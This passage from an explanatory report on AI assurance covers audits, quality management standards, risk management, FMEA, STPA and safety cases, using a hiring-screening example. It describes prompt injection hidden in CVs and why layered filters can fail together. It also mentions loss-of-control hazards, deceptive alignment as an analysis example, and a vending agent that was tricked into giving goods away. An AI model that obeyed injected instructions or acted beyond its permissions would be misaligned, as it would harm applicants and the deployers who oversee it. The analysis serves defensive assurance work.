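One of their two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors ask who could be affected and how, and barely look at the software. In the mapping stage, they interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. They realise that the booth may not work for autistic customers, or for people from cultures where smiling isn't expected in formal photographs.

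The auditors then collect the documents, and may have to write any that the product team never produced. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In testing, the auditors try to trigger the failures on their list, and find that the booth works worse for some under-represented groups. In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on what to fix. They might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. An audit of that tool might lead the company to cancel the project.

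The procedure covers what to write down more thoroughly than what counts as passing. The auditors compare the product with the company's own ethical principles, so the audit will be vague if those principles are. Raji and colleagues note that engineers will want to know how close to equal the error rates for different groups must be. They suggest that the field could develop such thresholds, as safety engineering has, but don't propose any.

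Schuett later examined internal audit in the corporate sense, which by definition is independent of management. Raji and other colleagues published *Outsider Oversight* in 2022, on how to design a system of third-party audits. The frontier developers built their safety frameworks around dangerous capabilities, which the 2020 procedure did not cover. That procedure's closest successor in law is probably the record-keeping that the EU now requires for high-risk systems, because Raji and colleagues took their design history file from medical devices, which are also regulated.

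### Quality management systems

A quality management system is the set of written procedures, roles and records a company uses to control how it makes its products. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. In the hiring example, this requirement applies to the screening firm, not to the model provider or the retail chain.

The firm must have written procedures for designing the tool, for testing it before, during and after development, and for managing data and risks. It also needs procedures for handling changes, monitoring the tool once customers are using it, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. It must state which managers and staff are responsible for each of these. The Act lets a small firm do this on a smaller scale, provided the system still protects people to the required degree.

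The harmonised standard for this is EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard under the Act on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering how organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, define, implement and maintain a quality management system. The standard turns the Act's list of topics into requirements that a company can work through and an auditor can check.

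The October step gave the standard legal weight. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that a company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement by the UK's national standards body, promises "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which is too broad. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements each standard covers. EN 18286 covers how a company manages its work, so following it creates no presumption that the company's tool is accurate or that its training data were suitable.

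ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system at any organisation that develops or uses AI. The system must include a policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside certification body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers, and it may leave out controls from the standard's list if it gives reasons. It also largely sets its own objectives, whereas the objective under EN 18286 is legal compliance. Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this is what "quality" means in that standard.

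Suppose the screening firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows EN 18286. Its procedure requires it to test each update on 2,000 CVs and forbids release if agreement with expert recruiters falls. The previous version agreed with the recruiters on 90% of CVs. The new one agrees on only half of the 40 CVs from people who took a long career break, but on 93% of the other 1,960. Overall agreement rises to about 92%, so the firm releases the update. Everyone followed the procedure and all the records are in order, but the update treats applicants who took a long career break much worse.

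An auditor could miss the fault and might still be right to renew the certificate, because it covers the management system. If staff had skipped the test to meet a deadline, an auditor could have noticed the missing record. The management system should also help once complaints arrive, because the firm can trace the update, withdraw it and change the test. So the retail chain should treat the certificate as some evidence that the firm works in an orderly way, and still ask for results on the kinds of applicants the chain gets.

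For hiring tools, the Act doesn't require an outside body to check the quality management system before sale. The firm verifies its own compliance with Article 17, so the wording of the standard has more influence than it would if an outsider also judged the firm. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work. The request is reasonable because companies will use these standards to judge themselves.

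### Can a company assure its own work?

The argument against companies assuring their own models is that whoever assures a model needs to be independent of the people who profit from it, competent to judge it, able to inspect it, and able to stop its release. If a company's own staff can't meet all four conditions, the company can't assure its own work.

Independence is the condition insiders most clearly fail to meet. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the product they audit. Schuett adds that developers often evaluate their own models during training, and that staff have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate because a pause would cost the company so much. Reporting directly to the board helps, but Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors. The board also has a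 commercial interest. Outsiders can have such interests too, since a company that pays for an evaluation can choose another evaluator next time.

A company's engineers may know its models better than anyone, but knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how to audit a company. Schuett found few candidates with both skills. He recommends a mix of training professional auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing.

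Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors may see only a model's outputs, while internal auditors can also examine training data and intermediate versions early enough to change the product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that sending a model questions and reading its answers isn't enough for a rigorous audit. However, one criticism of the three lines model is that even internal risk staff may see only what developers choose to show them, without realising it.

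In most cases, neither internal auditors nor outside evaluators have the power to stop a release. Internal auditors report to a board, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. Outside evaluators usually have no access to the board unless a law or contract provides it. But access helps only if a board member acts on the warning. In 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o even though testers had told the company that it felt slightly off.

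Outsiders often lack the access and power needed to assure a model, so the argument does not establish that only outsiders can do it. It is much stronger as an argument about what someone downstream can conclude from a company's approval. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious flaw. A careful checker approves 20 of the flawed models and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so about 2% of the approved models are flawed. A checker under commercial pressure approves the same number of sound models but 70 of the flawed ones, so nearly 8% of the approved models are flawed, not much better than the 10% with no check. The screening firm sees the word "approved" in both cases and cannot tell from it which rate applies.

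Schuett wants internal auditors, outside auditors to complement them, and eventually regulation, because developers should not be able to "grade their own homework". Internal auditors can find faults that outsiders would miss, and outsiders can check whether anyone suppressed those findings. For this to work, the company's staff must be able to talk to the outside auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

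In October 2026 this became a public dispute. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny, The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October and reported that the dismissals were over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

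The researchers dispute this. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

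The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that would help an attacker, and working with an outside evaluator doesn't entitle an employee to share all of them. But "sensitive information" is a broad category, and almost anything worth telling an evaluator about an incident could fall into it. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases the same way.

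The case bears on the independence argument even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The company employed the researchers, wrote the policy on what they could share, investigated them and decided the outcome. It may have done this fairly, but METR and OpenAI's customers can't tell. The researchers also fear that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen even if nobody meant to silence them, because staff who don't know what they were allowed to share may tell outside evaluators less.

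Schuett suggests that internal auditors could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They are independent of management but inside the company, so an employee can show them confidential material without leaking it. In a dispute like this one, they could also examine the evidence and tell the board whether the policy was clear and whether managers had applied it consistently. They could not end the dispute, and employees would trust them only if they had already shown some independence.

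Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice requires providers to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives examples. Staff feel comfortable raising concerns, managers act on internal reports, and the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are better tests of a company than an organisation chart, and an anonymous staff survey could show whether OpenAI's researchers are more afraid to speak. But METR is a non-profit evaluator, not a public authority, so the example about retaliation doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells METR too much.

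## Managing the risks of a whole system

A model provider can test a model for months without seeing the prompt, the CV reader or the recruiter that will later be part of the same system. The system developer, in this case the screening firm, is responsible for managing the risks of the finished product. The firm can find instructions in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, in the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, and in the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

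### The risk management cycle

All three describe roughly the same cycle. A company identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each risk is, and evaluates which risks it can accept. It treats the others, monitors the results and starts again.

Suppose the screening firm suspects that its tool marks people down for career breaks. It runs 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one in each pair has a two-year gap, and finds that the gap lowers a candidate's ranking by eight places on average. The firm had set a limit of two places, so it removes all dates from the model's input. A few months later, the retail chain complains that the tool can't distinguish recent experience from experience gained twenty years ago. Removing the dates has reduced one risk but created another, so the firm has to repeat the process.

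Article 9 is the only one of the three with legal force. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to run this process throughout the system's life. They must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so the firm has to choose its two-place limit before it sees the result of eight. Under the Article, the firm should first remove or reduce a risk through design, then add controls for what remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, so a line in the manual about career breaks isn't enough if the firm could have fixed the ranking.

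ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. It advises companies to consider "the whole system", including its effects on the environment and on stakeholders. NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) explains that these are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence, although most users would start with governing and mapping. A firm can probably follow both the ISO guidance and NIST's framework with one set of procedures, since NIST has published a comparison that pairs almost every part of the ISO process with a NIST function. NIST is revising the framework.

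| | Article 9 | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law for high-risk systems | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance |
| What counts as a risk | Possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights | Anything that could move an organisation away from its objectives, for better or worse | Possible effects on people, organisations, society or the planet |
| When residual risk is acceptable | When the risk from each hazard and the overall risk are "judged to be acceptable" | When it meets criteria the organisation has set | When it is within the organisation's risk tolerance |

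### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

None of the three gives a number. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where no law or industry guideline does. It does say that if severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, a company should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks.

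The bigger difference is that ISO/IEC 23894 starts from the organisation's objectives, while Article 9 concerns the risk to the applicant. Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists four ways to treat a risk under the standard: modify it, avoid it, share it with a third party, or retain it. If the screening firm buys insurance against discrimination claims, it shares its own risk with the insurer, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects is no better off, so the insurance does nothing towards meeting Article 9. A company could follow the ISO standard conscientiously and still fall short of the Act, particularly if its objectives don't include treating applicants fairly.

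Article 9 also requires the firm to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. Suppose the firm finds ten faults, each of which makes the tool reject one in 200 suitable applicants. The firm might accept any one of these faults alone. But if they each affect different people, the tool rejects ten in 200 suitable applicants, or 5%, which is much harder to defend.

The Article doesn't specify who judges or by what standard. The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this unworkable and argued for considering reasonableness and costs. The final text requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and covers only risks that they can reasonably mitigate through design or information. Lawyers still disagree about whether this lets a provider weigh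 costs against benefits. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 rejected CVs, for example, would take a person about 833 hours, or nearly 17 hours per suitable applicant if the review found 50. The firm and those applicants may disagree about whether that is too much.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on this subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The German consultation on the draft ran until 11 November, according to the page for it from DIN, the German standards body (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). Unlike the ISO approach, the draft is not meant for managing risks faced by organisations. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so for now the screening firm sets its own pass mark. The firm can at least make that mark easy to check by writing the figure, the reasons for it and the date in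 the records that will go into its technical file.

### Is safety a property of the model?

If a model provider could make a model safe once and for all, system developers would have much less to do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this is mostly impossible. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a model's output causes harm usually depends on what somebody does with it. A phishing email can consist of ordinary sentences about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment that comes with it.
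2. The model often can't see that part. A fraudster can ask for the email and add the link afterwards.
3. The model therefore can't tell the fraudster's request from a marketer's, and has to help both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both would cost too much, because the model would have to stop writing emails.

The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses, which already exist and work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a model by how much risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They recommend using red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and having third parties lead it because a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it couldn't prevent.

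The argument works well for phishing, but it depends heavily on how much people lose when a model refuses, which varies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nudity, because people lose much less that way than if models refused to write any emails. So training a model to refuse can be a good safeguard even when the model lacks the context, provided people can do without what it refuses.

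The best objection is that some dangerous capabilities are present in every system built on a model. A model that can break into computer networks has that ability inside a homework helper as well as inside a security product. Suppose 1,000 companies build on it and each has to block hacking requests for itself. If 2% of them do this badly, attackers have 20 products to choose from. If the model provider had trained the model to refuse these requests, all 1,000 products would have started with some protection. With an open-weight model, an attacker can run the model directly, without any product's filters. Developers attach their frontier thresholds to models because these capabilities come with the model.

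O'Keefe (2024) takes roughly this position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than to its advice, which was that defences against misuse should "primarily" be outside models. They also denied that aligning models is useless.

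Later writing has mostly favoured the system view. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a product that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so it can do nothing but classify, however clever the model inside. The example is sound, but it works largely because the stakes are low. A tool for screening job applicants that was limited to "shortlist" or "reject" would be just as confined, but it could still reject every applicant over fifty.

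The growth of agents has weakened the claim that a model can't see the context. An agent that carries out a whole cyberattack sees the target, the break-in and the stolen files. But more context doesn't make a model a reliable judge. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was real made no difference. Developers therefore have reason both to improve the model and to keep defences outside it.

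The work still has to be divided among the organisations in the chain. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that an organisation take responsibility for a risk when it has enough information or capability to act on it constructively, or substantially more than the others have. Under this rule, the model provider tests the model for hacking ability, the screening firm tests how the tool ranks CVs, and the retail chain monitors what its recruiters do with the ranking. The rule works less well when the organisation able to act lacks the information, as the screening firm may if the model provider tells it little.

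### What a system adds to its model

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without wheels and steering. The parts around the model make it useful, and each of them can also create a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the screening tool, these might be:

| Part | Hazard | Safeguard |
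|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to prefer "stable careers" counts against people who took parental leave | Test every change to the prompt on pairs of CVs that differ in one detail |
| Retrieved data | The tool fetches last year's job description and ranks applicants against the wrong requirements | Check the date, and refuse to rank if the description has expired |
| Tools | The CV reader drops the right-hand column of two-column CVs | Compare the extracted text with the page, and send doubtful files to a person |
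| Permissions | The tool can edit the employer's HR database and overwrites applicants' records | Give it read-only access |
| Filters | A filter for abusive language blocks the CV of someone who moderated hate speech | Let a recruiter see and release blocked CVs |
| Interface | Scores to two decimal places make near-ties look like clear differences | Show broad bands instead of exact scores |
| Human reviewers | A busy recruiter approves the ranking without reading any CVs | Have recruiters judge a sample before they see the tool's scores |

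Nobody testing the model alone would find any of these. Several involve no error by the model, which can rank applicants correctly against last year's job description. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that changes in the documents a system retrieves can directly affect its outputs. The paper also lists timeouts and changes to data exchange formats among tool failures. These ordinary software faults often cause a visible crash in a conventional program, but a language model that receives half a CV will usually still produce a fluent assessment of the applicant.

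The filter is a safeguard that creates its own hazard, which shows why Article 9 requires providers to consider how their measures interact. Human reviewers need particular care because companies tend to rely on them to catch what other safeguards miss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the conditions that affect whether people notice and contain technical failures. Under NIST's framework, a system should also be able to fail safely, especially beyond the limits of its knowledge. For example, if the tool receives a CV in a language the firm never tested, it should pass the CV to a person instead of giving it a low score.

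### Looking for failures part by part

The screening firm could have thought of most of these hazards in an afternoon, but it needs a method to produce a more complete list. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the auditors used in the photo booth example, analysts start with the parts of a system or the steps of a process and record the causes and effects of each possible failure. The US military set out the method in 1949 and Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022).

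Analysts then score each failure for occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D), often from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

RPN = O × S × D

With invented scores, part of the analysis for the screening tool might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks down career breaks | Suitable applicants, many of them parents, miss the shortlist | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 |
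| CV reader drops a column | Applicants appear to lack experience they have | 6 | 6 | 7 | 252 |
| Tool retrieves an old job description | Tool ranks everyone against the wrong requirements | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |
| Model credits an applicant with a qualification they lack | Recruiter wastes an interview | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Model provider's API times out and the tool records a zero | Applicant falls to the bottom of the list | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |

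The firm would work on career breaks first, in large part because the problem is hard to detect. A recruiter looking at one CV at a time would never notice the pattern.

The numbers look more exact than they are. If another analyst scored career breaks 4, 8 and 5, the RPN would be 160, and the CV reader would become the priority. Multiplying can also hide a severe failure. The API fault has an RPN of 54, the same as a spelling mistake in the tool's comments would have if it scored 9 for occurrence, 2 for severity and 3 for detectability. A sensible firm would look at every failure with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its RPN.

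The scoring problem arose in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applied FMEA to a clinical process that used AI. The model fit easily into the analysis, which reduced the causes of a wrong prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model or an unsuitable input, such as a type of scan the model was not built for. But the scores were often subjective, and the paper calls the RPN a rather uncertain figure with possibly large variations. It also stresses that a hospital needs its own AI expertise to do the analysis. A small firm that rents its model probably needs that expertise too.

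FMEA works less well for more speculative failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which the part is a model's alignment training and the failure is "deceptive alignment occurs". The example rates severity as catastrophic and occurrence as "low but non-zero", which produces an extreme score. Almost any imaginable catastrophe would also get an extreme score, so the scores can't help a company choose between them. FMEA is more useful for the CV reader, whose failures the firm can count.

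*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes a wider version called AI-FMEA, which covers data, models, tools, people, organisations, attackers and governance. It also links each failure to a signal that would reveal it and a control that would prevent or limit it. For the dropped column, the signal might be a sudden fall in the average length of extracted CVs. However, the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that FMEA, as a bottom-up method, can't detect complex system-level ethical failures. Adding rows to the table doesn't entirely fix that, because some harm occurs even when every part works as intended.

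### Looking for unsafe decisions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also comes from safety engineering, but it starts with the harm. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025). The analysis has four steps, and a company can carry it out at the design stage or on a product already in use.

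Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the screening tool, one loss is that a suitable applicant misses a fair chance at a job. One hazard is that the retail chain rejects people for reasons unrelated to the work.

Next they draw the control structure. The model provider updates the model. The screening firm writes the prompt and decides when to switch to a new version. The chain's HR manager sets the shortlist cut-off, and the recruiter accepts or overrides the ranking. Feedback should run the other way, through complaints, records of overrides and information about how new staff turned out. The drawing already shows that nobody gets feedback about the people the chain rejected.

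The third step is to ask how each command could become unsafe. A controller can fail to give a command, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. In this case:

- The recruiter doesn't override the ranking when the tool has misread a CV.
- The recruiter rejects everyone below the cut-off when the scores near it are almost identical.
- The screening firm switches to a new model before testing it on the chain's kinds of jobs.
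- The HR manager keeps a cut-off chosen for 50 applicants when 500 are applying.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) breaks each unsafe command into five parts: the controller, the command, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances, and the hazard it leads to. The circumstances are easy to leave out, but they often determine whether a command is unsafe. For example, rejecting everyone below the cut-off may be fine when the scores are far apart.

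Finally, analysts work out why a reasonable person or a working program would give the unsafe command. The recruiter may have an hour for 300 applicants, or may think everyone below the cut-off is unqualified when the firm meant it as "read these first". The model ranks well, the interface displays the ranking correctly and the recruiter follows company policy. Because no part has failed, FMEA could easily miss the problem. The remedy is a constraint on the whole system, for example that no applicant receives a rejection until a person has read the CV, or that the chain interviews a few people from below the cut-off each month and compares the results.

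Recent studies have applied STPA to the risk of losing control of advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the hazard of a deployed model's capabilities or autonomy exceeding what its safeguards were designed for. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

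The hazard depends on the model and the system together, so a model provider can create it by releasing a better model, even if the screening firm changes nothing. A firm that accepts model updates automatically can't meet the constraint, because it can't check its safeguards against a model it hasn't yet seen.

Both methods depend on who takes part. A team without a recruiter may never learn that recruiters have an hour for 300 applicants. The published applications provide some evidence that the methods can produce sensible hazards and constraints, but weaker evidence that companies using them cause less harm. Testing that would require comparing incidents over several years. It makes sense for the screening firm to use FMEA on the software and STPA on the decisions around it, since neither takes much more than some staff time.

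### What happens when safeguards are combined

Most systems have several safeguards, and developers often assume that each one catches most of what the others miss. This assumption is less accurate when the safeguards tend to miss the same things.

Suppose some applicants hide text in their CVs telling the model to rank them first. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The firm installs two filters and tests them on 1,000 such CVs. Filter A misses 5%, or 50 CVs, and filter B misses 10%, or 100. If their misses are independent, B also misses 10% of the 50 that got past A:

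1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5

But A and B might both miss the instructions written in Polish. If B misses every CV that A missed, 50 get through, and B has added nothing. The separate test results would be the same in both cases, so they show only that between 0 and 50 CVs get through both filters.

The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Developers tend not to measure the last term. To find it, the firm can run B on the 50 CVs that got past A. If B misses 20 of them, the combined miss rate is 2%, four times the figure for independent filters. This test is easy to run, and buyers would do well to ask about it. Fifty CVs give only a rough estimate, so the firm should collect more examples that get past A.

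Filters that share a developer, training examples or an underlying model are likely to miss the same things. Barrett and colleagues warn of a similar effect across whole industries, where products built on one model can fail together. If five retailers use screening tools based on the same model, all five may reject an applicant whom the model misjudges. Human reviewers are less independent of the filters than they seem if they can see that two filters have already passed a CV.

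Attackers pose a greater risk because they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past both filters, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 5% chance, that rises to over 99%. Limiting how often one person can try may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third filter would.

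Each filter also blocks some honest applicants. If each wrongly blocks 2% of them, independently of the other, the two filters together block 3,960 out of 100,000. If there are also 1,000 attackers and the filters stop 995 of them, about four out of five blocked applicants are honest. The firm needs somebody to review blocked applications, and has to count wrongful exclusion as a risk in its own right.

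### When the system can act

So far the screening tool has only produced a list. Suppose the firm turns it into an agent that reads applicants' emails, looks up employers on the web, books interviews and sends rejections. The model may be the same, but its mistakes now have effects before anyone checks its output.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Some agents detect and correct their errors, but an uncorrected error can lead to more. For example, an agent that confuses two applicants with the same name may book an interview for the wrong one and reject the person who should have had it.

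Prompt injection also becomes more dangerous if the agent can email everyone in the database. A hidden instruction in a CV could previously win its author a better ranking. Now, one that gets past the filters could make the agent message all 4,000 applicants or forward their personal details to a stranger. Five CVs in 1,000 still get past both filters, but the damage each can do now depends on the agent's permissions. NIST's draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning (2026) now focuses on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December.

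Timing is also harder to control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that commands given at the wrong time or for the wrong duration could be especially hard to deal with, because people and AI can work at different speeds. If the agent handles one application every ten seconds and a recruiter checks the log at the end of an eight-hour day, a fault that appears in the morning can lead to 2,880 wrongful rejections. An STPA diagram would still show the recruiter as a controller with feedback, even though the feedback comes too late to prevent those rejections.

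Safeguards for an agent therefore have to limit what it can do as well as what it writes. The firm could let the agent draft rejections but not send them, and let it see only the applications for one job at a time. It could also require a recruiter's approval after every 50 decisions, which would limit the damage from that morning's fault to 50 decisions. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends similar measures from older industries, such as dividing a system into compartments so that damage can't spread, designing it to fail safely, and having a quick way to shut it down. It is better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, because a recruiter who has to click "approve" 300 times a day will soon stop reading.

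Systems of several agents can fail in further ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* mentions communication failures and behaviour that emerges from the group. For example, one agent might summarise a CV and leave out that the applicant's degree is unfinished, and another might then rank the applicant using that summary. Testing each agent alone could miss this error, much as testing the model alone misses faults in the system.

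A system's good record with one group of users can be poor evidence of how it will do with another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked. With improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", the system did substantially better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The journalists may well have tried harder than Anthropic's staff to trick it. The retail chain should be similarly wary of results from a pilot with friendly recruiters.

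Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that developers can define a system's limits at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a clear role. Agents strain all three assumptions. If an agent starts looking up applicants on social media, it adds a data source that the screening firm never assessed, although nobody changed the software. The firm can restore some of the Act's assumptions by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools and websites, and requiring a new risk assessment for any addition. This makes the agent less flexible, but the retail chain is still using the system that the firm assessed.

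## Safety cases and risk reports

After a developer has tested a model and looked for hazards in the system around it, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies using the model. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition, which requires a structured argument that rests on evidence and is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Each safety case covers one use of a system in one setting. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and people now write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

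The main claim in a safety case is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that a product will injure fewer than one user in a million. The evidence can include test results, logs and expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are whatever else must be true for the argument to hold, and a good safety case lists them.

A list of test results contains no argument that a model is safe. If a model provider publishes only that its model refused 300 out of 300 dangerous requests, readers have to work out for themselves whether 300 requests were enough and whether the testers tried hard. A compliance checklist entry such as "Red-teaming completed: yes" confirms only that the company did the work. The company could tick that box even if the red team had broken every safeguard.

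### A safety case for one kind of misuse

Suppose a model provider wants to show that criminals will get little ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) from its model. The model is capable of writing it, so the provider can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It has to rely on safeguards, in this case trained refusals and a filter. A small safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

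| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Over the next three months, users will get working ransomware from the model at most 100 times |
| Supporting claim A | Users will ask for ransomware at most 100,000 times |
| Evidence for A | Logs from the previous model |
| Supporting claim B | The safeguards fail on at most 0.1% of these requests |
| Evidence for B | Red-team tests |
| Supporting claim C | Every request passes through the safeguards |
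| Evidence for C | Records of who can use the model, and with which settings |
| Argument | 0.1% of 100,000 is 100, and C rules out other routes |
| Assumptions | The testers' requests resemble real ones, and neither the model nor the filter will change for three months |

The arithmetic is simple, but writing it out lets a reader who doubts the conclusion see which line to dispute. For example, a more capable model might attract more criminals than the old logs suggest. A reader could also accept every line and still think that 100 is too many. The safety case can't settle that disagreement, because how much risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement.

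Supporting claim C is easy to take for granted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Even perfect test results for the filters would have been irrelevant to those chats.

Full safety cases are much longer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops one for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The main claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The case also contains supporting claims, evidence, "warrants" (what each step of the argument depends on) and "defeaters" (what could undo a claim). The paper argues that someone could make this case once RobotCorp has put the specified controls in place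 and produced the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy yet. This is a sensible use of a safety case, because a company that writes one early can learn which tests it needs to run.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence that developers can use, including empirical evidence from testing and red-teaming, comparative evidence from benchmarks, operational evidence from real use, and mechanistic evidence that explains why a model behaves as it does. Developers usually rely mostly on testing, so it matters how much a given number of tests can establish.

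### How much 300 clean tests establish

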